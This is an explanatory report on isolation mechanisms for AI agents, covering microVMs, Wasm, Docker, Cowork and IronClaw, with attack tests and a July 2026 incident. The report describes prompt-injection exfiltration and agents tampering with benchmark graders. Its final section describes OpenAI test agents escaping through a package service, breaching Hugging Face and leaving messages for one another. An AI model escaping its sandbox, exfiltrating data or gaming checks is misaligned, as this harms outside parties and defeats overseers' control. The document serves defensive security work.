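Docker now offers microVMs alongside its containers on programmers' own computers. Sekaran and Selajev argue in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that containers suit packaged applications, whereas a coding agent works more like a developer with a laptop. The agent installs packages, starts databases and builds container images, often working for hours. Each Docker Sandbox therefore has its own kernel, file system, network and copy of Docker's engine, the program that builds and runs containers.

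In a Docker Sandbox, the agent controls a private Docker engine inside the microVM, so it can have administrator rights and run as many containers as it likes. Docker enforces the limits on network access and credentials from the host. Users of Claude Code's shell sandbox, by contrast, have to run Docker outside the sandbox. Since September 2026, Docker has also offered hosted sandboxes that work with the same commands, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

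Containers and microVMs differ less on a laptop than Docker's comparison suggests. Scott points out in *Docker has always used microVMs* that Docker's desktop program for Mac and Windows has run containers inside a small virtual machine since 2016, and treats the whole Linux kernel in it as untrusted. An agent that escapes its container must still escape the virtual machine to reach the laptop, but it may reach the user's other containers, which share the virtual machine's kernel. Running each agent in its own microVM removes this risk.

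### Claude Cowork

Anthropic didn't expect the office workers Claude Cowork is meant for to judge whether a shell command is safe, so it chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. Cowork runs a virtual machine on the user's computer, using Apple's virtualisation software on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store.

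In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model. No process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so a user could not carelessly approve running a command outside it, as can happen with Claude Code's sandbox. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond at all. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to that code.

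Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, because they had been hard to audit there and some need to work with programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software the user has installed, and company administrators decide which ones to allow. This looks like the larger concession, because if the agent can call a server that controls a local database, the virtual machine doesn't protect that database.

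Isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor their employees' computers for attacks. Their monitoring software registers the virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring.

### Nitro Sandboxes

In November 2026, AWS announced Nitro Sandboxes, which isolate each container at the hardware level, as a virtual machine does. AWS describes their performance as near-native. The feature also works with pods, the small groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that every sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel, and that one line in a pod's settings turns the feature on.

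Running a microVM inside a server rented from AWS tends to be slow, because that server is usually a virtual machine already. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that AWS avoids this by running the sandbox beside the rented server. The sandbox draws its memory and processor time from that server, but the Nitro hypervisor keeps the two apart. This hypervisor does little more than divide up processors and memory. The software for networks and storage runs on separate computers in the same case.

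Customers can choose between two modes. Isolated mode protects the host and neighbouring workloads from a compromised sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators, and lets the customer withhold secrets until there is cryptographic proof of which code the sandbox is running. For an agent, this proof can show that the approved program received the secrets, but not how the model will use them.

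AWS charges nothing extra for the sandboxes, but InfoQ lists several limits: no direct access to GPUs, at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the computing power on servers whose processor cores each run two threads. The last limit is probably another defence against leaks through shared hardware. Vaughan-Nichols considers the system trustworthy because Nitro has been in use since 2017. That record supports trust in the hypervisor more than in the new software that starts and manages the sandboxes.

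### Folders, credentials and permitted destinations

A separate kernel does not protect whatever the user shares with the guest. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Even without permission to delete, the agent can presumably overwrite a good report with a bad one. A link inside a permitted folder can also point to a file outside it, so Cowork's software has to check where a link leads before allowing access.

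An operator can discard a microVM after every session, along with any malware in the guest, but files in the user's shared folder remain. If one of those files contains a hidden instruction, the next session's agent may read and follow it. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more of their memory and settings between sessions.

Credentials need their own limits because a virtual machine does not restrict what an agent can do with a full-access cloud key that an operator passes into it. Cowork gives each virtual machine a token with reduced rights that is valid for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

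*AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) notes that customers who use Nitro Sandboxes still have to restrict an agent's outbound calls themselves. AWS Labs, which publishes sample designs, combines gVisor with a list of allowed destinations in its sandbox for agents.

Such a list can let data out even when it is enforced correctly. An outside party showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a shared file could make Cowork send a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account, through an Anthropic address that Cowork must be able to reach. Anthropic then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that lets requests through to that address only if they carry the machine's own session token. It put the proxy there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. Code that took full control of the virtual machine might be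 able to interfere with the proxy.

Anthropic now treats allowing an address as allowing everything a program can do there, including uploading files. It could narrow that permission in this case because it runs the service and issues the tokens. An operator whose agent needs GitHub does neither, and would need another way to tell the user's account from an attacker's.

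## IronClaw and WebAssembly for an agent's tools

WebAssembly, or Wasm, runs an agent's code without giving it an operating system, whereas a container or a microVM gives it a complete Linux system. Browser makers designed Wasm so that web pages could run strangers' programs quickly, and programmers now also use it on servers and inside agents. They write a tool in a language such as Rust or Go and compile it to Wasm, which a program called a runtime then runs on the host.

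### Memory, host functions and WASI

By itself, a Wasm program can only compute in a block of memory that the runtime sets aside for it. The program identifies each location by its distance from the start of the block, so it can't refer to the host's memory. The runtime translates the program into machine code and ensures that any access beyond the end of the block stops the program. The program can sort a list or search a text, but it can't open a file, contact a server or check the time.

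For anything else, the program has to call a host function, which is ordinary code that runs outside the sandbox with the host's access. The program passes it values such as a file name, and the function checks them and either does the work or rejects the call. A Wasm program can call only the functions its host chose to connect, whereas Linux offers its system calls to every program unless an operator blocks them. A tool that adds up numbers may need no host functions.

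WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of host functions for files, clocks, random numbers and network connections, so a tool written for one host can run on another that supports it. To grant file access, the host opens a folder in advance and passes it to the program, which can then open only files inside that folder. A program that receives no folder can still call the file functions, but it can't open any files.

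Forgetting a permission rule is less dangerous when a tool starts with no access. In Claude Code's shell sandbox, a credentials file stays readable unless someone blocks it. Under WASI, a tool fails if someone forgets to grant it a folder it needs, so the user finds out.

The drawback is that someone has to know in advance what the program needs. That is hard for an agent but much easier for a tool that summarises files, because the tool has fixed code and one job.

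### One tool in IronClaw

IronClaw, an open-source personal assistant from NEAR AI, runs tools this way. Its developers modelled it on OpenClaw, a popular agent that works with its user's files, email and accounts and can install skills from public marketplaces. Those marketplaces are a good reason to confine each tool separately. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one major marketplace and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials.

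Suppose the test-fixing agent has saved the library's release notes in a folder called "context". It calls a tool that summarises a file by listing the headings and the first sentence under each. IronClaw loads the tool from two files, the Wasm program and a list of the permissions it needs. The list's only entry lets the tool read files in the context folder. The tool's author writes this list, and a dishonest author could ask for every folder, so a user should read it before installing the tool.

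IronClaw validates the program and translates it into machine code once, when it registers the tool. It checks the program's digital fingerprint each time it loads the tool, to detect tampering. It starts a fresh copy of the program for every call, with a time limit, a cap on computation and, by default, at most 10 MB of memory, according to IronClaw's documentation for version 0.22.0.

The model's call names the file with the release notes, and the program passes that name to a host function called workspace-read. *WASM Sandbox*, a guide to IronClaw, explains that the host decides whether to allow a read by comparing the start of the path with the granted folders. This path starts with "context/", so the host reads the file and copies its text into the program's memory. The program picks out the headings and sentences and returns them.

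Now suppose the tool's author has hidden code in the program that looks for passwords in a folder called "private". The program calls the same function with a path in that folder. According to IronClaw's *WASM Tool Sandbox Interface*, which documents an early version, the function returns nothing, as it does when a file does not exist, so the hidden code can't tell whether there is a password file. A legitimate tool that lacks a permission gets the same result, which probably makes the missing permission harder to trace. IronClaw then discards this copy of the program, so nothing in its memory carries over to the next call.

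That early interface has six functions, which let a tool read files, write to a log, get the time, make a web request, call another tool and check whether a stored secret exists. The interface has no function for changing a file, and IronClaw does not give tools access to WASI's file functions.

### Web requests and shared messages

A tool that needs the web gets a list of allowed hosts and paths. IronClaw makes the request on the tool's behalf, so it can check the full address before encryption, which Claude Code's proxy normally cannot do. It can allow one part of a service, such as paths on OpenAI's server that begin with "/v1/", and refuse the rest. It attaches the login key only after approving the address, and the tool's code never holds the key.

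The sandbox does not make the tool's output safe to act on. If the release notes contain an injected instruction, an accurate summary may repeat it, and the model may follow it using a different tool. IronClaw searches outside text for known injection patterns, which will catch some injected instructions. But it keeps the results of all its tools in one list of messages, so one tool's output can influence the next call even though neither tool can access the other's memory. Pirch and colleagues observed this in all four agents they studied. They suggest giving each tool call its own context, with only the data the operation needs.

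### Tools outside the sandbox

Pirch and colleagues reported in May 2026 that IronClaw runs a tool in Wasm if the agent calls it directly, but not if the agent reaches it through an MCP server. An MCP server is a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. According to IronClaw's developer guide, *Tool System*, an MCP server has full access to the system and manages its own credentials, and IronClaw cannot prevent it from leaking data.

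The guide recommends Wasm for tools that handle sensitive credentials, such as those for banking or sending email, and MCP where a good server already exists. Users have a strong reason to choose MCP because they can install ready-made servers for GitHub, Notion and many other services, whereas they would have to build a Wasm tool themselves in Rust. IronClaw's Wasm tools also cannot keep a connection open in the background. The model calls both kinds of tool in the same way, so the call doesn't show whether the tool is sandboxed.

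As of May 2026, the front page of NEAR AI's *IronClaw* project says that all untrusted tools run in Wasm, but its system diagram lists built-in and MCP tools beside the Wasm ones. The statement can be true only if the user has good reason to trust every MCP server, and many users will have installed theirs for convenience.

Pirch and colleagues write that "sandboxing is only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that every action that could do harm has to pass through a check that can stop it. Saltzer and Schroeder made this requirement, which they called complete mediation, one of their design principles in 1975. In the example, the summarising tool cannot read the private folder, but an MCP server on the same computer can. If an injected instruction gets the agent to use that server, the attacker does not need a flaw in Wasm to reach the folder.

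### Sixteen attacks on IronClaw

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on IronClaw 0.24.0, mostly with its default settings. They ran the agent in a virtual machine, sent it messages or gave it a hostile skill, and monitored the system from the kernel to see whether the forbidden effect occurred. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Seven attacks succeeded and five failed. The other four did not apply, for reasons such as IronClaw lacking the relevant feature. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw.

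Four of the five attacks in the category that Pirch and colleagues call sandboxing failed. The failed attacks included attempts to rewrite the agent's own program, list its environment settings (which can contain secrets) and collect credentials from the user's files. The fifth succeeded in making the agent change its own configuration, which the researchers attribute to a minor mistake in IronClaw.

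Most of the seven successful attacks had little to do with Wasm. One user could obtain or alter a secret that another user had given the agent, and could find out who else had been in contact with the agent. An attacker could also get the agent to message a stranger or erase entries from its log. The agent already had access to these conversations, contacts and channels but had no rule about which user could ask for what, so confining its tools more tightly would probably not have helped.

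The seventh attack made the agent fetch an arbitrary web page, although IronClaw's Wasm tools can contact only addresses on an allowlist. Pirch and colleagues do not say which route the request took. It may have gone through a tool outside the Wasm sandbox, or the allowlist may have been broad enough to permit it. The same attack failed against NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox and filters all its traffic.

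A stronger model made little difference. The main test used an open model, Qwen 3.5, and six of the seven attacks also worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the seventh, GPT-5.5 looked up the other user's secret but returned only a censored version.

### Wassette

Microsoft's Wassette is an MCP server that runs each of its tools in a separate Wasm sandbox, so a tool can use MCP and still run in Wasm. An agent that supports MCP can use Wassette to load new tools from an online registry.

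Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) demonstrates Wassette with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The user tells Copilot to load a tool that fetches web pages, then asks Copilot to summarise a Microsoft blog post. The tool starts with no network access, so Copilot asks the user for permission to contact that one website. Once the user agrees, the tool fetches the page and Copilot summarises it.

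The user first turns off Copilot's own tools for fetching and browsing. Microsoft includes this step to make sure Copilot uses the new tool. It also happens to meet the condition that Pirch and colleagues set, at least for web pages, because Copilot could otherwise fetch the post by a route that Wassette does not control.

An operator can also write the permissions in advance. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives an example policy file that lets a tool read and change a workspace folder, read one settings file and contact one server. Wassette denies everything else. The agent can also call other Wassette tools to add and withdraw permissions while it works. Whether this is safe depends on the program running the agent asking the user each time. If the user has approved all tool calls in advance, an injected instruction could presumably get the agent to widen a tool's access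 and then misuse it.

Wassette may also not be ready for important work. Gitpedia's *Wassette*, a copy of the project's front page from June 2026, warns that the software is in early development and not ready for production.

### Shells, package managers and native libraries

Wasm would be poorly suited to running the whole test-fixing agent. Its test suite starts many other programs, which a Wasm program normally cannot do. An ordinary shell mainly starts programs, so it does not run in Wasm unchanged. Package managers also need to start programs, and they download software built for Linux or macOS. Many Python libraries contain code compiled for a particular processor and operating system, which someone would have to rebuild for Wasm, if that is possible.

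Moving even a single tool to Wasm takes work. Microsoft's documentation says developers would have to rewrite existing MCP servers for Wassette, as functions that compile to Wasm instead of free-standing servers. Microsoft called porting existing applications the biggest barrier to adoption and was working on tools to make it easier. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then and could do much of the rewriting, but someone would still have to check that the new version behaves like the old one.

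In return, a Wasm tool starts quickly and uses less memory than a container, though Microsoft, which makes this claim, gives no figures. As with microVMs, a fast start matters most to an operator who wants a clean copy for every call.

An operator can run the shell in a container or microVM and tools from strangers in Wasm. IronClaw does something similar, since it also offers Docker containers for running jobs.

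### Flaws in Wasmtime

IronClaw and Wassette both use Wasmtime, a runtime maintained by an industry group called the Bytecode Alliance. A flaw in Wasmtime can let a program access memory outside its assigned block. The program may then be able to reach the memory of the process that runs it, and in IronClaw that process also handles the login keys.

The Wasmtime project disclosed four security flaws in 2025 and rated them low in severity, in notices such as Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11* (2025). It disclosed 12 more on a single day in April 2026. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) rates two as critical, seven as moderate and three as low. The team found 11 of the 12 with new tools based on language models. Neither critical flaw affected the combination of compiler and processor type that production systems have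 used most.

vuln.today's *Wasmtime*, a list of published flaws, includes two more from October 2026, each with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. By 20 November, Debian, which distributes Wasmtime as part of its version of Linux, listed 56 Wasmtime flaws with 2026 identification numbers.

The rise from 4 to 56 mostly reflects how much harder people are now looking for flaws. The Bytecode Alliance writes that some of those it found in April had long been in Wasmtime, so users in 2025 were less safe than that year's count suggested. The April search lasted three weeks and found nothing new in the third, yet 40 of Debian's 56 came later. Half of those 40 affect only versions released since the search, which suggests that new code keeps introducing flaws. The project has fixed these flaws, but an operator who installed Wasmtime a year ago and hasn't updated it now has a sandbox with several publicly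 known flaws.

### Broad host functions

Some of the year's flaws were in host functions. Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (2026) announces a high-severity flaw in Wasmtime's implementation of WASI, where a file function did not fully enforce a limit on writing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw in the same group of functions, rated medium severity at 6.5. In both cases the program stayed inside its own memory, but the host function carried out a forbidden operation for it because its check was incomplete.

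A host function can have the same effect without any flaw if its developer makes it too general. If a developer gives the summarising tool a function that runs any shell command on the host, perhaps to convert one unusual file format, the tool can read the private folder, send its contents away and install software by passing text to that function. Wasmtime still confines the tool's memory, but this doesn't protect the host because the commands run outside the sandbox.

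IronClaw's function for calling other tools carries some of this risk. A Wasm tool can call only the tools listed in its permissions, but through them it can do whatever they can do. If one of them is an MCP server with full access to the computer, a few lines of hostile Wasm could use that access. A user reading the permission list would see only the short name of another tool.

Developers can also make a host function much narrower than any rule about files or addresses. If an agent has to comment on issue 745, as in the earlier example, the host could supply a function that takes only the comment's text and posts it there. A hostile tool could still post something false or offensive, but it could not use the function to comment on any other issue.

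## Side-by-side comparisons of agent sandboxes

People who want to confine an agent usually choose a finished product that combines an isolation mechanism with rules on files, network access and credentials, so two products with the same mechanism can protect quite different things. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026) compared four products for the security company Kudelski Security, two that use process isolation (nono and OpenShell) and two that use microVMs (Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox).

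### Nono, OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox

Nono restricts a program on the user's own computer, using Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The limits last until the process ends, so an agent that reads an injected instruction halfway through its work cannot loosen them. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that a newer feature gives each tool call its own narrow permissions instead of one broad permission for the whole session. The tool receives a "phantom key", apparently a stand-in for the real one. The same concern applies to stronger sandboxes, because an agent with too many permissions inside a container or microVM "still holds every key it was handed".

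NVIDIA describes its OpenShell sandbox as combining Landlock for files, seccomp for system calls and a network that starts closed. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) explains that OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox but lets the user change the network rules while the agent works. The user can therefore give the test-fixing agent access to another website as it runs, but has to create a new sandbox to give it access to another folder. A network rule can also specify the program and the kind of request. In one example, the download program curl may send requests to GitHub that read data but not requests that change it. Claude Code's proxy normally cannot distinguish between these two kinds of request.

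The two microVM products have different defaults. Docker Sandboxes automatically shares the current project folder with the agent, whereas Microsandbox shares only the folders that the user names before starting it. Docker blocks outbound connections until a rule allows them. The Microsandbox website offers "public egress with task-level policy", which suggests that its sandboxes can reach the public internet unless the user narrows the rules. Both products can keep real keys away from the agent. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) explains that a Docker proxy on the host adds the credentials to the agent's requests, while Microsandbox gives the agent placeholders instead of the keys. As with masking in Claude Code, the agent can still use the access that a hidden key gives.

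### Six attacks on four sandboxes

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026) tested four sandboxes with real agents and found that none blocked every attack. The testers built a fake application containing a file of access keys and put a folder of fake secrets elsewhere on the computer. They then turned off approval prompts and told agents running Claude Opus and Sonnet to break out. The six types of attack were reading the keys, reading files outside the project folder, writing files outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out, and running dangerous commands.

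Claude Code's built-in sandbox on macOS was strong against forbidden writes, but the agent read the whole file of keys and sent it to an outside host. The sandbox's list of allowed hosts starts empty, and trying to reach an unlisted host normally triggers an approval prompt. The transfer likely went through because TNG had turned the prompts off. A company that runs agents unattended would need the setting that makes the proxy reject unlisted hosts.

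Nono could not block the file of keys on Linux because the file was inside a folder the agent was allowed to use. Landlock, which nono uses on Linux, works from a list of permitted folders and cannot exclude a single file inside them. Programmers often keep such a file in the project folder, so they would have to move it before nono could protect it.

TNG built the other two sandboxes itself. The first, a wrapper called OMAC, blocked the file of keys and all access outside the project folder, and sent network traffic through a proxy. The second was a container with an empty file in place of the keys. The agent had administrator rights in the container and deleted its entire file system, but the host was unharmed. Because TNG designed both the test and two of the sandboxes, its specific findings about Claude Code and nono are more useful than the ranking. The agents were also told to attack,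 so the test measures what an agent can do when it tries, not how often agents try.

### SideKernel's survey and feature tests

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, the microVM sandbox for Apple computers. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 never had. Seven of those 35 said their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient, so the survey may count some people as working without a sandbox when they have one.

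The 33 current and former users named three main obstacles. Eight had trouble with network connections between the sandbox and their computer, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine current users reported no significant difficulties.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, 11 knew of no good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. These answers only partly support Prasakis's premise that ease of use is the way to get more people to use sandboxes. A sandbox that is on by default might do more for this group than one that is easier to install.

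The survey's respondents are not very representative of programmers in general. Prasakis recruited them through professional contacts, Georgia Tech and a startup community in Zurich, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the real share of users with a sandbox to be well below 38%.

Prasakis based 23 yes-or-no tests on the three obstacles: nine on sharing files, five on networking and nine on setting up the environment. One test checks whether a user can paste an image into a Claude session inside the sandbox, and another checks whether an installed package survives a restart. A product passes if it has a built-in way to do the job, even an awkward one. Prasakis compared five microVM products that run on Apple computers but could not get a sixth, VibeBox, to work.

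| Product | File sharing (9) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The sandboxes tied for the top score differ in security. Five of the tests cover blocking all traffic, allowing only chosen sites, showing which sites the agent contacted, storing the agent's own login safely and storing other secrets safely. Docker Sandboxes passes all five, but SideKernel passes only the tests for blocking all traffic and storing the agent's login. A SideKernel user can cut the agent off from everything except Anthropic's model, but cannot allow just one more site. Microsandbox fails both tests on storing secrets, although its website now describes placeholder credentials. It may have added them since the tests, or Prasakis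 may not have counted them as a secret store.

Prasakis developed SideKernel, chose the tests and ran them, and acknowledges the bias. Fixed pass criteria reduce favouritism in the scoring but not in the choice of tests. More importantly for a sandbox, the tests cover features rather than resistance to attack, so a product with a serious flaw in its virtual machine software could still score 23. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

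### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, examined the underlying mechanism by running five products on the same Linux server without an AI agent. Three were microVM products: Microsandbox, Arrakis and E2B, which uses Firecracker. The other two were gVisor and Daytona, which uses containers.

One set of 28 checks looked for host details visible inside the sandbox, such as the host's processor model or disk serial numbers. Daytona revealed ten, gVisor two, Arrakis one, and E2B and Microsandbox none. These details do not let an agent escape, but they can help an attacker choose which flaw to exploit. Daytona revealed most of its ten because it shares the host's kernel, so other containers would probably reveal many of them too.

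The microVM products differed more in their inner defences. Firecracker's system-call filter allowed its own process to make 55 kinds of call, compared with 24 in its 2020 design. Microsandbox had no such filter, so an attacker who took over its virtual machine software would face fewer obstacles on the host. Daytona, which uses containers, also had no filter because it runs them with Docker's usual protections turned off, so its results make containers look somewhat worse than they need to be.

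Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four published escape flaws in runc during the period they studied, two in Firecracker, one in the software under Arrakis and none in gVisor. The software under Microsandbox had no published flaws of any kind, but they do not count this in its favour because they found no public automated testing programme or academic study that would have uncovered any. gVisor's lack of published escape flaws is stronger evidence of security, since Google tests it continuously and in public.

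How recently a sandbox was updated can matter as much as its design. The developers of these mechanisms usually released a fix as soon as they announced a flaw, but E2B's self-hosted version had used the same release of Firecracker for 399 days, and Arrakis had gone more than 471 days without an update. Both lacked fixes for serious flaws. Daytona, which had the weakest boundary of the five, was up to date. These figures are from May 2026, and a new release would change them.

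### Threats and boundaries

No published comparison appears to measure all four boundaries on the same agent tasks. The four products Kudelski Security compared include neither gVisor nor Wasm, Prasakis tested only microVMs, and TNG tested neither microVMs nor Wasm. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left out Wasm and used no agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists benchmarks that measure other things, such as whether models can break out of containers with known weaknesses or whether they will run risky code at all.

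Tools for a fairer test are starting to appear. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototype sandboxes, which use Wasm, Apple's containers and QEMU respectively. All three follow the same protocols and work with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi, so a researcher could give one agent the same tasks in each sandbox.

For now, a comparison has to rely on how each mechanism works and on evidence from separate tests. The table covers each mechanism with the rules an operator would normally add to it.

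| Threat | Process isolation | User-space kernel | MicroVM | Wasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion on the host | Stops it outside writable folders | Stops it outside writable shared folders | Stops it outside writable shared folders | Stops it outside writable granted folders |
| Flaw in the host kernel | Leaves the host exposed, less so with a strict filter | Shields most of the kernel | Shields most of the kernel | Shields most of the kernel, depending on host functions |
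| Secrets readable inside | Depends on file rules | Depends on what the operator shares | Depends on what the operator shares | Depends on what the host grants |
| Data sent to an allowed address | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Misuse of valid access | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Depends on host functions |
| Exhaustion of memory or processor time | Depends on added limits | Depends on added limits | Confines it to the guest's share | Depends on the runtime's limits |

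The mechanisms differ clearly only in the row on kernel flaws. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) divides a sandbox into seven layers, and isolating running code is just one of them. The others include files, the network, data protection and action control, and an operator has to configure them whichever isolation mechanism they use.

Which files an agent can delete depends on which folders it can change. Sharing a folder as read-only protects its contents, but it also prevents the agent from repairing code there. A Wasm tool that has no folder and no function for changing files cannot delete files.

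**Kernel flaws.** Under process isolation, a strict seccomp filter blocks access to some of the faulty kernel code but also breaks some software. A microVM shields most of the host's kernel without breaking that software, though a flaw in KVM can still expose the host. gVisor also shields most of the kernel, but programs that need Linux features it lacks will fail. Pillar Security points out that security under gVisor depends on whether gVisor itself is correct. Wasm programs make no system calls themselves, but a host function that runs shell commands restores access to them. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for financial agents, uses Wasm for "bulletproof isolation", but this year's flaws in Wasmtime show that the description is too strong.

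**Secrets.** Sandboxes differ more in which files they expose by default than in their mechanisms for protecting secrets. Claude Code's shell sandbox can read nearly all the user's files by default, while containers, gVisor, microVMs and Wasm tools normally start with access to none of them. All of these designs expose a key left in a folder shared with the agent, and all of them work with a proxy that adds credentials outside the sandbox.

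**Allowed addresses.** All four let data out to an address that the operator has approved. Underhill (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, reports that researchers at the security company Lasso got data out of NemoClaw and OpenShell through trusted tools and approved connections. OpenShell's rules on request types and IronClaw's rules on paths reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, because even a request to read a page can carry information in its URL.

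*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) examines coding benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a program marks. An agent can cheat on some of them by tampering with the marking, because the marking program runs where the agent worked or trusts files that the agent wrote. A microVM would not stop these attacks, since they use only access that the benchmark grants. The paper's remedy is to separate the marking from the agent's work. Similarly, if an agent might delete a failing test, somebody has to keep a copy of the tests where the agent cannot change it.

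Wasm has a different entry in this row because a host function can be limited to posting a comment on one issue, and a Wasm program can reach outside its sandbox only through its host functions. An operator could give an agent in a microVM an equally narrow tool server, but that agent may also have a shell, a network connection and a key.

**Memory and processor time.** Landlock and Seatbelt restrict what a program can access, but not how much memory or processor time it uses, so a runaway test suite under nono can slow down the whole computer unless the user sets other limits. Control groups can cap the memory and processor time of containers and of gVisor. A limit on the number of processes stops a faulty program from starting endless copies of itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that only gVisor had such a limit by default, and Daytona offered no way to add one without changing its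 code.

A microVM gets a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of virtual processors. On a server with 64 GB of memory, Microsandbox's default guest had about half a gigabyte, so a runaway program would crash the guest long before it filled the host's memory. The host can still run short if an operator starts too many guests. Wasm programs have resource limits only if the host sets them, as IronClaw does. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) treats resource isolation as an attack surface separate from memory protection, for which Wasm is better known.

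## Two security tests of July 2026, at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking skills at two organisations acted against real outsiders. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but it failed. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the sandbox did not fail, but the testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access.

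Both organisations had switched off safeguards included in the customer versions of the models, mainly the classifiers that block help with cyberattacks. Testers have to remove these safeguards to find out how much damage a model could do, because otherwise the test measures the classifiers as well as the model. The sandbox then matters more than it does for an ordinary coding agent, because the agents are instructed to attack computers and the sandbox is meant to limit which ones they can reach.

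### A package service with its own internet connection

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve hidden text as proof. Each run had its own container with a shell, Python and other tools. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says it set the network rules separately from the container because some work needed web pages or software packages and some needed neither.

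The containers had no direct connection to the internet. To let agents install software, OpenAI ran a service inside its own network that downloaded packages from public sites and passed them on. The agent with the failing test would need a similar service to go back to the old version of its library. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it still described the environment as "highly isolated", with package installation as the only network access.

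The agents reached the internet through the package service. They then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and looked there for answers to their tasks. They copied private code and some private data, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their own network. They connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

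OpenAI had also missed earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI then fixed the flaws it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents found another way through the service. The repairs had fixed particular flaws without changing the design, which still relied on a complicated program to separate untrusted code from the internet.

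Anything that a sandbox can reach is part of its boundary. The package service had an internet connection that the containers lacked, so an agent that could misuse the service could use that connection too. The rules on the containers' connections could not prevent this, because they had to let the containers reach the service. These agents made an internal service do something OpenAI did not intend, whereas an agent that sends data to an allowed website uses the site as its owner intended. The tool servers that Claude Cowork and IronClaw leave outside their sandboxes need the same scrutiny, because an agent can reach them.

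The agents also found ways to leave messages for one another in the shared package service, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone in its own container. One agent's discovery could then help agents in other runs, including later ones. Separate containers do not isolate runs that can all write to the same place. Shared access also makes the risk of escape harder to estimate, because the likelihood that one agent finds a way out in a single run does not account for agents building on each other's attempts, as these did.

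Most public information about the incident comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore does not independently check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June, or of the agents' last week inside OpenAI's network.

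### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI moved all work in this environment to microVMs, temporarily blocked all outbound connections, and cut the environment off from the package service, which it later removed. In August, OpenAI described a longer-term design with three main parts.

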